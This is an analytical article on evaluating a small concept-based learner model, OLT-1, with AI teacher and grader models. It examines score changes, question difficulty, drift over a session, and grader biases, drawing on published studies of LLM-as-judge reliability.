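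The old scores in this comparison differ from the overnight run's averages, which were 25% for understanding and 10% for good verdicts, and the developer doesn't explain why. Josh T's *Origin Part 4* reports a batch of 100 rounds from about the same time that scored 28.3% and 13.1%, so the baseline may come from a single batch like that one. The choice of baseline hardly affects the comparison of understanding scores, but it determines whether the share of good verdicts fell by 2 points or rose by 2.

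### Is 58% the real score?

The re-test shows that the teacher's instructions had a large effect. The model's weights were the same, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Even if the old score was based on only 100 replies, the true difference would probably be between 17 and 43 points. It is less clear what caused the rise, and whether the new score measures what OLT-1 understands.

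#### Questions and rubric changed together

The developer describes the change as "bad" verdicts becoming "awkward" ones, and credits most of it to the rubric. But the re-test used new prompts, so the replies Qwen graded were new too. Some may have passed because the rubric was more generous, and others because a question of three or four words is easier to answer.

In the Rasch model from earlier, a rise from 28% to 58% with the same learner requires the sum of difficulty, severity and threshold to fall by about 1.3 units. The published results would look the same whether the whole fall was in difficulty or in the threshold. Running the old and new prompts under both rubrics would have shown how much each contributed.

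The rule about half-right answers applies only to compound questions, and none of the new simple prompts were compound, so partial credit can explain little of the gain on those prompts. Most of that gain must come from easier questions, the rule about "I don't know" or Qwen becoming more lenient in general. Partial credit could have mattered more at the casual and hard levels. The developer lists no change to the instructions for hard prompts, but he doesn't say how many prompts of each level the re-test contained. If the re-test had a larger share of simple prompts than the overnight run, that alone would have raised the score.

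The category called "several concepts at once" shows how much the test had changed. Its score rose from 13% to 50%, but the new instructions allowed only one concept in a simple prompt and two in a casual one, so the two scores almost certainly measure different things.

#### Part of the rise follows from the definition

If the score counts every verdict except "bad", a rule that forbids "bad" for some replies automatically raises the score. Suppose a learner answers 100 compound questions, 10 fully correctly, 40 half correctly and 50 wrongly. The score is 10% if the grader calls half-right answers "bad", but 50% if it must call the same answers "awkward".

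That may well be a fairer way to score a beginner, but it is a decision about what should count as understanding, and the size of the improvement depends on it. According to the developer's figures, the share of replies judged awkward rose from 14% to 46%. The next table shows the results if an awkward reply earns no credit, half credit or full credit.

| Credit for an awkward reply | Old instructions | New instructions | Change |
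|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 12% | −2 points |
| Half | 21% | 35% | +14 points |
| Full | 28% | 58% | +30 points |

The same verdicts are therefore consistent with a small decline or a doubling. Josh T also acknowledges that Qwen still misjudges replies, now mostly by marking them awkward. Some of these were probably correct answers that Qwen marked down, and others may have been poor answers that the new rules kept out of the bad group. Depending on the mix, anywhere from 12% to 58% of the replies could have been right, even before allowing for mistakes among the good and bad verdicts.

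#### Good verdicts did not increase

The developer takes the steady share of good verdicts as a sign that the new rubric had not made passing too easy. This would be a reasonable check if only the treatment of half-right answers had changed. But the re-test also used easier questions and now counted every on-topic "I don't know" as good, so the share of good verdicts should have gone up.

Chance may be part of the reason. With about 100 replies on each side, a change from 14% to 12% is compatible with anything from a real fall of 11 points to a real rise of 7. OLT-1 may also have rarely said "I don't know" to the simpler questions, so that the new rule seldom applied. Or Qwen may have failed to apply the new rule, as it had mostly failed to apply the old one.

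A later discovery suggests that Qwen was marking correct answers down for their style. In *Origin Part 6*, Josh T reports that Qwen graded the reply "it floats. less dense." as awkward because of "incomplete phrasing". OLT-1 often answers in fragments like this, so a grader that penalizes them would seldom rate its replies as good. If that happened in the re-test, the 12% figure understates how many answers were correct, and the new instructions had not fixed the grader.

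#### One hundred replies are not many

If 58 of 100 replies pass, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere between 48% and 67%. The number of graded replies was probably a little under 100, because Josh T later gave the score as 57.8%, which is impossible with 100 replies. The largest total below 100 that produces that score is 90, with 52 passing. The smaller total hardly changes the margin, but it suggests that some rounds ended without a usable verdict.

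The category scores are far less certain. With fifteen categories, each would have had about six or seven replies. The 67% for counting could be 4 passes out of 6, which is compatible with a true rate between 30% and 90%. The 80% for comparison could be 4 out of 5, which is compatible with a true rate between 38% and 96%. Both ranges lie above the old scores of 18% and 16%, so these two categories probably really changed to some degree. The evidence for classification is weaker, because a learner whose true rate was still 22% would pass at least three of six questions about one time in eight.

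The developer reports only five of the fifteen categories and may have picked the ones that improved most, but the others probably improved too. If all categories were equally common, the totals imply that the other ten rose from about 25% to about 52% on average.

#### Other scores do not settle it

OLT-1 scored 44 to 47% in the same month on its own set of 79 tests, which doesn't depend on Qwen's verdicts. This is close to the bottom of the plausible range for the re-test. But Josh T found that the set covered only 83 of the 311 concepts, so the result can't confirm or rule out 58% for the model as a whole.

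Later results varied even more. Josh T writes that the same OLT-1 weights scored 0% with Qwen and 29.3% with Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. OLT-1 scored 65.6% in a later run with Gemma, but 97 to 100% on a fixed set of tests. He also found that Qwen's prompts drifted back towards adult language after about 25 rounds. He later stopped using AI teachers.

Some of these figures describe a different model from the one that took the re-test, because Josh T replaced the decoder around this time. The results near 100% were also misleading, because the new decoder was matching the same phrases that the tests used. When he typed "how are you", it answered "i don't know". It isn't clear whether the version he had re-tested also matched phrases. But if 58% had been a real baseline, later scores should have been comparable with it, and they changed with almost every new grader or set of questions.

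### What the audits establish

A low score from the old grading loop could not show that OLT-1 was a weak learner, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on the re-test. The developer compared Qwen's prompts and verdicts with the instructions he had given it, and readers can do the same with the examples he quotes. He had asked for simple prompts and received statements that joined three ideas. The rubric accepted "I don't know" on unfamiliar topics, but Qwen called that reply good only 6 times out of 216. Qwen also graded a true statement about ice as bad.

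OLT-1 may still have been weak. Even in the re-test, with easier questions and a more generous rubric, Qwen rated only about one reply in eight as good. The published figures can't show how much of this low rate was due to the learner and how much to the grader.

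## Why does a capable model ask questions that are too hard?

Capable models judge difficulty poorly and tend to underestimate how hard learners find questions. Strict instructions can keep a teacher to simple questions for a while, but the effect may fade during a long session. Such instructions can also leave the teacher with so little to ask that it repeats itself.

### What "simple" means to a large model

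Josh T traces the hard questions Qwen asked OLT-1 to his instructions to Qwen. The instructions listed what the learner could talk about, such as physics, emotions, comparisons and quantities, and told Qwen to keep it simple. Qwen then wrote short sentences that combined several items from the list, like the one about heavy rocks and fear.

This explanation is plausible, because "simple" could mean short, made of common words, or limited to one idea, and in text for adults a sentence with two ideas usually counts as simple. The new instructions ended compound questions at the simple level. They were more exact and also asked for the voice of a curious four-year-old. But the developer changed several things at once and doesn't say whether he also removed the list of skills, so we can't tell how much the list contributed.

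Models also ask for several things at once when they have no list to follow. *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025) compared human tutors with models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. In turns that contained a question, the human tutors asked 1.5 questions on average, while the models tended to ask three or four. The researchers link the models' teaching style to training that rewards complete replies that settle a matter in few turns. The models also found out less about the student, with most eliciting only 40 to 45% of the facts that the real student had revealed to a human tutor.

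Two of the three researchers work for Polygence, a tutoring company that had spent months refining the instructions for a tutor based on GPT-4, but even the number of questions it asked per turn remained inconsistent. Newer models asked between one and two questions per turn after further training on transcripts of the company's own sessions. However, Polygence has an interest in showing that its transcripts are valuable, and the students in the models' conversations were simulated. One version of GPT-4o asked only about 1.3 questions per turn before any such training, so the habit of asking several questions at once is common but not universal.

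### How well do models judge difficulty?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 models to estimate the difficulty of 4,183 questions from the US medical licensing exam, Cambridge English reading tests and the SAT, a US college admission test. Each model saw the question and its correct answer. The researchers then compared each model's ranking of the questions with a ranking based on real students' results, using a correlation that is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated.

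The average correlation was 0.28. Qwen2.5 7B, from the same family as OLT-1's teacher, reached 0.24. The best model, GPT-4.1, reached 0.44, and the newer GPT-5 reached 0.34. If difficulty roughly follows a bell curve, a correlation of 0.28 means that a model correctly picks the harder of two questions about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The models also tended to underestimate difficulty, with their estimates clustered towards the easy end of the scale. A teacher with this bias could aim at the right level and still write questions that are too hard, because it would rate hard questions as easy.

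Li and colleagues call the likely cause the "curse of knowledge". At least 90% of the models they tested could answer 70% of the medical questions that ranked in the hardest third for students. A model's own success therefore gives it little information about where students struggle. Its difficulty ratings didn't predict its own mistakes well either. When a model got one question wrong and another right, it had rated the one it missed as harder only about 56% of the time.

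Telling a model to act as a weak student hardly helped. Accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point, and Qwen2.5 7B did slightly better on three of the four question sets when told to act weak. Telling a teacher to imagine a four-year-old may therefore change its wording without improving its estimate of what a four-year-old can answer. Averaging a model's estimates across several student roles raised the mean correlation from 0.28 to 0.35, but the researchers attribute this gain to noise cancelling out rather than to successful role-play.

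These results are about people taking exams, and a small language model may struggle with different things. A model that was never trained on counting can fail a question that a five-year-old could answer. The models in these studies also rated existing questions rather than writing new ones.

Research on written questions is more mixed. *From Model to Classroom* (2025) found that AI-written reading questions for Portuguese elementary pupils were about as difficult as human-written ones, but the models' difficulty ratings agreed better with experts' opinions than with pupils'. The reading text and the multiple-choice format probably did much to set the questions' level, and a teacher in open conversation has neither.

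*Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty* (2026) found that, in a university data science course, a model's difficulty labels did not match how hard the questions proved to be. The labels instead followed the length of the text and the model's own tags for the type of thinking involved. The study covered one institution, and students answered most questions correctly, which makes differences in difficulty harder to detect. Still, it suggests that a word limit alone is weak protection against questions that are too hard, since a short question like "What is time?" can be difficult to answer.

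### Why questions get harder during a session

The new instructions worked for only about 25 rounds, although OLT-1's developer had believed that they solved the problem. Josh T then measured how often banned words appeared. He doesn't define this rate, but it is presumably the share of prompts with at least one banned word.

| Rounds in the session | Banned-word rate |
|---|---|
| 0–24 | 0% |
| 25–49 | 62% |
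| 50–74 | 71% |
| 75–99 | 82% |

It isn't clear which model these figures describe. The text of the post attributes the drift to Qwen, but the table omits Qwen and lists the same onset (round 25) and peak (82%) for Mistral 7B, another model he tested. The post also quotes a question about "the thermodynamic properties of phase transitions" as typical of Qwen by round 31, but in the table that is the round when Gemma 2 9B starts to drift.

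The number of sessions is missing too. In a single session with 25 prompts per row, each prompt would count for 4%, but none of the three later rates is a multiple of 4%, so the developer must have combined several sessions or left some prompts out.

This explanation also conflicts with the re-test, which ran for 100 rounds and reportedly produced no compound questions at the simple level. If the re-test was one long session, some of the banned conjunctions should have come back. Perhaps the developer split it into shorter sessions, or the banned-word list mainly covered difficult vocabulary.

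His solution was to end every session after 25 rounds and start again with an empty conversation. By his figures, about 54% of the prompts in a 100-round session would contain banned words, compared with none in four 25-round sessions.

Restarting makes sense because the model processes the whole conversation before each new message, and the instructions become a smaller share of it as the conversation grows. If the instructions take up 300 words and each round adds 40, they make up 88% of the text after one round but only 23% after 25. Any hard question the model asks also stays in the conversation as an example for later ones. Both effects would grow gradually, but the recorded rate jumped from 0 to 62%. The jump could mean that the conversation had exceeded the amount of text the model could process at once, so that some of the instructions were dropped. The developer doesn't report checking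 this.

*Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2025) provides better evidence of drift. CEFR is the European scale for language learners. The researchers instructed four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, including Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, to tutor at beginner, intermediate or advanced level. The same model also played the student, with a separate record of the conversation. Each model held 30 nine-turn conversations per level, for a total of 360 across the four models. The researchers measured the tutor's messages with readability formulas based on word and sentence length.

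The instructions worked on average. Beginner messages were the easiest to read and advanced ones the hardest, with a gap of 12 to 17 points on one common readability scale. But within nine turns, messages at all levels generally became harder to read, and the differences between levels shrank. A teacher's language may therefore become harder well before the first banned word appears.

The simulated student may have contributed. Its instructions did not mention a level, so it could have written fluent Spanish that led the tutor to ask harder questions. This explanation is less likely for OLT-1, because its own replies stayed short. But OLT-1's teacher also wrote improved versions of those replies, which could have had the same effect if they remained in the conversation.

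A developer can also check each question separately from the teacher. Salhan and colleagues did this with a program that chose among candidate messages partly by their predicted difficulty. The program applies the same rule every time, though its difficulty predictions can be wrong.

### How repeated questions shrink the evidence

Josh T eventually replaced Qwen with Gemma 2 9B, which drifted less than Mistral and correctly graded all six of his sample replies. But in 200 rounds, Gemma produced only 26 distinct questions. After he made it rotate through subcategories, the number rose to 135.

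The limits that keep questions easy probably encourage repetition. Restricting a question to one concept, at most ten words and a small child's vocabulary leaves fewer possible questions, and a language model favours the most probable ones, such as "Is water wet?" Short sessions can make this worse because the teacher starts each one with no record of what it has already asked, so the developer has to keep that record separately.

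Repeats matter because they add less information than new questions. If the learner always gives the same reply to a question and the grader always gives that reply the same verdict, asking again adds nothing. In general, the effective sample size is

n ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

n is the number of rounds, k is the average number of times each question comes up, and r is the correlation between verdicts on the same question. With 26 questions in 200 rounds, k is about 7.7. The table shows the effective sample size and, in brackets, the margin of error in percentage points for a learner that passes half the time.

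| Distinct questions in 200 rounds | Verdicts on repeats always agree (r = 1) | Verdicts partly agree (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 (±7) | 200 (±7) |
| 135 | 135 (±8) | 161 (±8) |
| 26 | 26 (±19) | 46 (±14) |

The formula assumes that every question comes up equally often. If one question took up 100 of the 200 rounds and 25 others came up four times each, the effective sample with r = 1 would be smaller than 4.

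In the Gemma run, a filter caught the duplicates, so they mainly wasted time. But the developer doesn't say how many distinct questions Qwen wrote in its 2,455 overnight rounds. If there were only 500, the margin of error around the 25% score would be about 4 points instead of 2.

A small set of questions also covers little of what a learner knows. If each of Gemma's 26 questions tested one concept, they covered at most about 8% of OLT-1's 311 concepts. They were probably among the most ordinary questions possible, so even a precise score on them would be weak evidence of how well OLT-1 knows the other concepts.

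### Does the model write and grade at the same level?

When the teacher is also the grader, a developer can test whether its idea of a level is at least consistent. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative-Evaluative Agreement*, propose having a model write an answer at a chosen skill level and then score that answer. If x is the intended level, on a scale from 0 to 1, the requirement is

average score of answers written at level x ≈ x

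An answer written at 0.3 should therefore score about 0.3. The test uses answers, but it examines whether a model can represent a level below its own, which a teacher also needs to do when writing questions.

The researchers tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a programming course. They created 150 imaginary students, each with a separate level for each of 24 skills. Claude received a student's levels and an assignment and wrote the code that such a student would hand in, including deliberate mistakes. In a separate request, it scored the code against the course rubric. Six assignments per student produced 7,788 pairs of intended and observed levels.

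The correlation was 0.70, so the scores accounted for about half the variation in the intended levels. On average they were 0.06 too high. When the researchers sorted the levels into eight bands, only 35% of the scores fell in the intended band. The error was largest at the bottom of the scale, where skills that the imaginary student lacked entirely still scored about 0.20. The researchers think Claude had trouble writing truly incompetent code and left traces of the missing skills in it.

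Agreement varied greatly between skills. The correlation was 0.88 for code that checks a value before storing it, which is easy to spot, but −0.03 for polymorphism, a design technique that lets different kinds of object respond to the same command. A high correlation did not rule out a large bias. For one skill, the correlation was 0.83, but the scores were on average 0.26 too high.

The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse. Its scores were 0.31 too high on average, and it placed 88% of the imaginary students in the top group, compared with 24% for Sonnet. Sonnet's results may therefore not apply to a small teacher model running on a home computer, although the study tested only these two models and one subject.

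Answers that are correct but have incomplete reasoning may be particularly difficult for models. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared what ten models wrote with their own later evaluations, and the two agreed only 46% of the time on such answers. According to the paper, this raw rate shouldn't be compared with the rates for other kinds of answer, because the agreement expected from chance differs.

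#### Errors the check cannot see

Suppose the writer's answers are better than intended by an amount g, and the scorer's marks differ from the true level by e. The observed score is then

x + g + e

The check measures only the sum of the two errors. If the sum is 0.06, the writer may have written slightly too well, the scorer may have been slightly generous, or larger errors may have partly cancelled. People have to score some of the answers to separate the two errors.

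If g and e cancel completely, the model passes the check but is still wrong. For example, it might write a "beginner" answer that it intends to be worth 0.2 but that really deserves 0.5. If its scorer overestimates beginners in the same way, it will also give the answer 0.2, matching the intended score. But a real learner whose answer deserves 0.5 will also get 0.2. This resembles OLT-1's case, where the same model wrote "simple" questions that were too adult and graded simple replies harshly.

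Lee and colleagues consider exact cancellation unlikely because writing and scoring use different instructions and so take different paths through the model. Partial cancellation seems more likely, since both tasks draw on the same training.

One remedy is to use separate models. *Framing, Judging, Steering* (2026), a test of how well students reason with AI, used GPT-4o mini to write simulated learners' work and GPT-4o to grade it. The main pattern in its results also held with graders from a second company. Using different models guards against the quirks of any one, but Li and colleagues found that models' difficulty estimates agreed more with each other than with students' results. Two models can therefore make the same errors in estimating difficulty.

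Fixed programs can also share errors with a learner. In *Origin Part 7*, Josh T describes phrase-matching tests that OLT-1 passed by matching the same phrases.

Lee and colleagues recommend trying an assessment on 10 to 20 real students before relying on simulated ones. For a teacher loop, the equivalent is to have a person who knows what the learner has covered grade a sample of the learner's actual replies.

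## Why does an AI grader mark correct answers wrong?

An AI grader can mark a correct reply wrong because the rubric lacks a rule needed to judge it, because the grader doesn't apply a rule in the rubric, or because the grader's steady tendency to favor replies with some feature, such as full sentences, outweighs the rubric. OLT-1's replies include a likely example of each cause. Developers need to identify the cause, because adding a rule only helps if the rule was missing. More capable graders make fewer mistakes overall, but they aren't always less biased. Fixed programs also mark correct answers wrong.

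### The rubric lacks a rule

Qwen tested OLT-1 on why ice floats but metal sinks, and graded the reply "bad" because it explained only the ice. According to Josh T, the old rubric described the verdicts in three lines, and he added rules for half-right answers only later. Qwen therefore had no guidance on how much the missing half should count, and no rule excluded a grade as harsh as "bad".

Suppose a grader gives a true but incomplete reply 1 for truth and 0.5 for completeness, and passes any reply with a weighted average of at least 0.7. If w is the weight on completeness and the rest is on truth, the average is 1 − 0.5w, so the reply passes only if w is 0.6 or less. If the rubric lists both criteria without weights, the grader could follow it and either pass or fail the reply.

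*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines the same gap in comparisons between two replies, where one may be safer and the other more concise. Graders pick a winner anyway, without stating the trade-off they made. According to the paper, better reasoning helps a grader apply the rules but can't supply a missing one. Comparing the grader's choices with people's may not expose the problem either, because the grader and the people can pick the same reply even when the rubric favors neither reply.

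Human examiners also disagree when a rule is missing. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam essay that three examiners scored 1, 7 and 8, though all three agreed that the final answer was correct. The candidate had reasoned about a good-faith exception without citing its section number. One examiner treated the missing number as decisive, while the other two took off a little credit. Three AI graders gave scores in between. No examiner thought the essay deserved the average of their scores, 5.3, and a more capable grader couldn't find the right score until someone decided whether candidates must cite the section.

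A similar gap may explain some of the errors in *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which compared an AI grader with human raters on answers to legal questions. The raters accepted 72% of the answers, and the grader accepted 62.1%. The grader rejected 15% of the answers that the raters accepted. These made up 10.8% of all answers, while answers that only the grader accepted made up 0.9%. Some of the rejected answers were factually consistent but not specific enough for the grader. A rule about how specific an answer must be might have narrowed the 10-point difference in pass rates.

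### The grader does not apply a rule

Qwen mostly graded replies like OLT-1's "i haven't learned that yet" as "bad", even though the rubric accepted them on unfamiliar topics. Repeating the rule would probably not have helped. Josh T believes Qwen had come to treat "bad" as its default verdict. He doesn't say whether Qwen had the list of OLT-1's 311 concepts when it graded. Without that list, it could only have guessed which topics were unfamiliar, so it may also have been unable to apply the rule.

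*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 18 models apply clear rules. The models checked 2,458 yes-or-no criteria, each applied to a research report or to the record of an AI system's work on a programming task. The researchers had removed criteria that were ambiguous or combined several conditions, so missing rules can explain few of the errors. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages a grader's success rate on criteria the work meets and its success rate on those it doesn't, so guessing scores 50%. The best scores were 94.7% on reports and 89.4% on programming tasks.

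The researchers then read the wrong verdicts of leading models and found two main patterns. Sometimes a grader accepted work that met only part of a criterion, which is a false pass. At other times it added demands that weren't in the criterion, such as particular wording or an extra explanation, which led to false fails.

Graders can also replace the rule they are given with a different one. In a controlled test in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, graders compared replies on five yes-or-no criteria and were given a strict rule for choosing the winner. Under that rule, meeting more criteria was not enough on its own to win. Graders still made 577 choices that the rule did not support and that stayed the same when the replies swapped places. In all 577, they chose the reply that met more criteria.

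A grader's written comments don't always match its score. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) tested AI grading of two computer science exams and found that an instructor's ordinary edit could create two incompatible instructions. When this happened, the graders' scores no longer followed the rubric, but their comments still did. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a grader of mathematics solutions correctly named the student's main error in two of the cases discussed but still gave too high a score. Such a grader would look reliable to someone who read only its comments.

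The remedies for this cause change how the grader works. Peng and colleagues found that checking four or five criteria in one request lowered every tested model's accuracy in grading programming work, often by 10 points or more, so checking one at a time is safer. Taking the majority verdict from repeated runs of the same grader helped for the first three to five votes but hardly at all after that, because the remaining errors were systematic. *SoK* (2026), on grading legal answers, proposes a system in which code checks the grader's quotations and adds up the marks. A failed quotation check counts as a system error, and the candidate loses no marks for it.

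Telling a grader to be stricter or more flexible has less predictable effects. Strict instructions raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy at grading programming by 11.8 points but lowered the accuracy of Kimi K2.6, a stronger grader, by 9.2. Flexible instructions lowered accuracy for five of the six graders tested on programming.

### The grader prefers fluent text

Qwen marked OLT-1's correct reply "it floats. less dense." as awkward because of "incomplete phrasing". This was an objection to the reply's grammar, but the developer wanted to measure understanding. Josh T reports that Qwen also marked down "ice floats. less dense than water."

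The developer writes that the instructions accepted fragments by this time, but his earlier list of new rules doesn't mention fragments. If Qwen never received such a rule, part of the problem was again a gap in the rubric. He could have tested this by having Qwen grade the same answer as a fragment and as a full sentence, with and without a rule that grammar doesn't count, but he doesn't report doing so. If the full sentence still got a better verdict with the rule in place, the likely cause would be a bias toward full sentences.

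#### Can a token-based model grade a concept-based one?

Josh T draws a much broader conclusion from these verdicts. He describes OLT-1 as working with concepts and answering in fragments by design, whereas Qwen and Gemma process text as tokens. He argues that fluency and understanding usually go together in token-based models, so a grader that rewards fluency does little harm to them, but that OLT-1 can understand without being fluent. He believes the mismatch is "architectural" and that no rubric can correct it, because the preference for fluency is part of the grader's weights.

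The first part of this argument is reasonable. A grader that relies on fluency will underrate a learner that knows more than its grammar suggests, as it would a young child or a beginner in a foreign language. But the grader receives only the reply. It would presumably grade "it floats. less dense." the same way if a token-based model or a child had written it, so the mismatch is between writing styles, regardless of the learner's design.

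The developer's results also count against the claim. The same OLT-1 weights scored much higher when he replaced Qwen with Gemma, although both graders are token-based. Gemma graded all six of his test replies correctly, while Mistral graded only three correctly. Six replies are too few to show that Gemma is reliable, since a grader that is right 60% of the time would get all six right about once in twenty attempts. Still, a real barrier between token-based graders and OLT-1 should have affected Gemma too.

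He took Gemma's later, lower score as a sign that the barrier remained, because OLT-1 did almost perfectly on his fixed tests. But OLT-1 passed those tests by matching phrases, so the gap between the scores is weak evidence about Gemma. Josh T adds that by then the concepts barely influenced the decoder's replies, so OLT-1 was hardly a concept-based model in the sense his argument requires.

He doesn't report trying an answer key or worked examples of acceptable fragments. With a key such as "floats; less dense", the grader would only need to check for both ideas. His evidence suggests that Qwen2.5 favoured fluent text under his instructions, but it can't show that these remedies, or a different grader, would fail.

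### Small changes to the rubric's layout

A grader's scores can also change when only the rubric's presentation changes, not its wording. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025, *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*) began investigating this after they added one sample answer to a grader's instructions for a financial advice assistant and the scores of unrelated answers shifted.

The researchers tested five graders on four sets of replies. The standard instructions described the scores in order from 1 to 5 and included no reference answer. The researchers then reversed or shuffled the order, replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, or added a reference answer and told the grader what score it deserved. They set the graders to choose the most probable output each time, which reduces random variation.

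The table gives the percentage of scores that changed on the largest set, BiGGen Bench, which has 2,780 replies.

| Change to the instructions | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions from 5 to 1 | 24 | 24 | 29 | 46 | 31 |
| Descriptions in random order | 23 | 31 | 26 | 35 | 28 |
| Letters (E to A) | 18 | 20 | 25 | 31 | 25 |
| Roman numerals | 17 | 20 | 29 | 33 | 22 |
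| Reference answer worth 5 | 46 | 39 | 38 | 36 | 35 |

Most changes were small. Reversing the order moved GPT-4o's scores by 0.29 points on average and Qwen3-8B's by 0.53, so a score that changed typically moved by little more than one point. One point can turn a pass into a fail if the reply is close to the pass mark. Roman numerals changed 52% of Qwen3-32B's scores on a smaller set of 320 replies, the largest share for any new label or order.

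Reversing the order changed nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores, but their correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.52. GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.58. Many individual replies got different scores under the two layouts, but overall accuracy was about the same, so neither layout was clearly the correct one.

Reference answers had a more consistent effect. Including a reference answer worth full marks gave some of the best agreement with human scores, even though it changed more scores than most other edits. But when the reference answer was worth 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give other replies a score close to that of the reference. In a teacher loop, a single sample reply labelled "awkward" might therefore make the grader more likely to label other replies "awkward", so an example of a good answer would be safer.

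Li and colleagues did not measure how many scores would change if they reran the same instructions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*. Across seven graders and five test sets, a grader repeated its own verdict between 64% and 98% of the time.

Kim and colleagues also reversed the scale itself, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant the lowest quality, and then converted the scores back to the usual scale. On 1,600 summaries, GPT-4o mini agreed with its earlier scores 90% of the time under unchanged instructions but only 65% of the time after the reversal. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%. The reversal reduced agreement by more than 2 percentage points in 30 of the 35 combinations of grader and test set. They suggest scoring each reply in both directions and averaging the results, which requires one extra request per reply.

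OLT-1's grader rated answers "good", "awkward" or "bad" instead of using numbers, so it couldn't mistake a high number for a good grade. The order in which the rubric listed these words might still have affected the grades, but the developer doesn't report varying it.

### Length and the grader's own writing

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no sign that the 21 AI graders they tested reward long answers, a bias developers often worry about. The researchers showed each grader pairs of replies and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the grader's choice. The largest correlation was 0.010, for GPT-4o mini. They contrast this with work from 2023 that attributed 20 to 40% of the variation in verdicts to length.

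The finding is reassuring for comparisons between ordinary chatbot replies, but it may not apply to a learner like OLT-1. The study used one set of instructions and didn't compare full answers with fragments of three or four words. Its correlation also doesn't control for quality, so it could miss a bias towards length if the longer replies were often worse. Sometimes the instructions themselves favour length. The language model that graded Padovani and colleagues' child-like learner was told to mark down short replies, so its low grades for them don't necessarily show a bias in the model itself.

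A grader may also favour text like its own. Norman and colleagues didn't measure this effect, but they cite a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, which found that language models recognise and favour their own writing. The study by Peng and colleagues offers some indirect evidence against a large effect. Four models had produced the programming work, and the ranking of the 18 graders by accuracy stayed similar whichever model's work they checked, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. A strong preference for related models would probably have changed the rankings more. However, accuracy rankings could miss a slight leniency towards AI-written text that all graders share.

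We can't tell from OLT-1's case whether Qwen prefers writing like its own or just fluent writing. Qwen writes in full sentences, so a fragment is both less fluent and less like Qwen's writing. The distinction would matter for a learner that trains on its teacher's corrections and gradually picks up the teacher's wording, because its score could rise without its answers becoming more accurate.

### Is a stronger grader a fairer one?

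Josh T argues that a more capable grader isn't always better for a model at an early stage, and compares the problem to marking a first-grader's work by the standards of a college entrance exam. The comparison confuses the examiner's ability with the marking standard, since a highly educated person can grade a first-grader fairly if the marking scheme suits first-graders.

His experiments don't test the claim either. He tried 15 models as possible teachers, including a 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and chose one with 9 billion. But he also based the choice on how well the models followed instructions when writing questions and how quickly they drifted, and he published grading results for only two of the models.

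Studies with human labels generally favour stronger graders. In Peng and colleagues' test on research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7%, while Llama 3.1 8B, the teacher in several of the BabyLM loops, scored 51.6%, barely better than guessing. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the newer and similarly sized Qwen3.5-9B scored 88.1%. The reports averaged 7,100 tokens, so Llama 3.1 8B may do considerably better on a short story.

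Norman and colleagues measured agreement with the correct verdict after removing the agreement expected by chance, so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. On a set of difficult questions with objectively correct answers, GPT-4o scored 0.31, GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.88.

Yet more accurate graders aren't always less biased. When the researchers showed each pair of replies in both orders, an unbiased grader would have picked the first reply half the time. GPT-5.4 was off by 8.3 percentage points, GPT-4o by 4.5 and the small GPT-5.4 mini by 1.3. Qwen3 8B was off by 19.2 points, even though it almost always repeated its own verdicts. Kim and colleagues also found that the larger of two Qwen3.5 models was more sensitive to the reversed scale on four of the five test sets.

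Strong graders also differ in how strict they are. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was strict on programming work, often treating optional steps as compulsory, but more lenient on research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern. The errors of these two models and Gemini 3.1 Pro overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on programming. So which correct replies are marked wrong depends a good deal on the grader, even among models with similar accuracy.

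No grader can be very severe without failing correct answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) calculates the minimum. If a grader accepts a share A of all answers and a share ρ of them is right, it must reject at least this share of the right ones:

1 − A/ρ

If A is larger than ρ, the minimum is zero. In the earlier worked case, the harsh grader passed 26% of answers when 60% were correct, so it had to fail at least 57% of the correct ones, however accurate its judgments were. It actually failed 60% of them, because it also passed a few wrong answers. In some settings, harshness isn't the usual problem. At their default threshold, the graders in this paper accepted 62 to 87% of answers, including 18 to 55% of the wrong ones.

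### Fixed programs fail correct answers too

Fluent writing doesn't raise the score a fixed program gives, but the programmer has to foresee every acceptable answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) tested a program that accepted an answer only if it exactly matched the answer key. The program rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones, so it measured a success rate of 48% when the true rate was 82%. Many of the rejected answers were paraphrases or incomplete lists, and some conflicted with keys that were partly wrong. A looser program, which checked whether the reply contained the key's answer, rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted 2 wrong ones.

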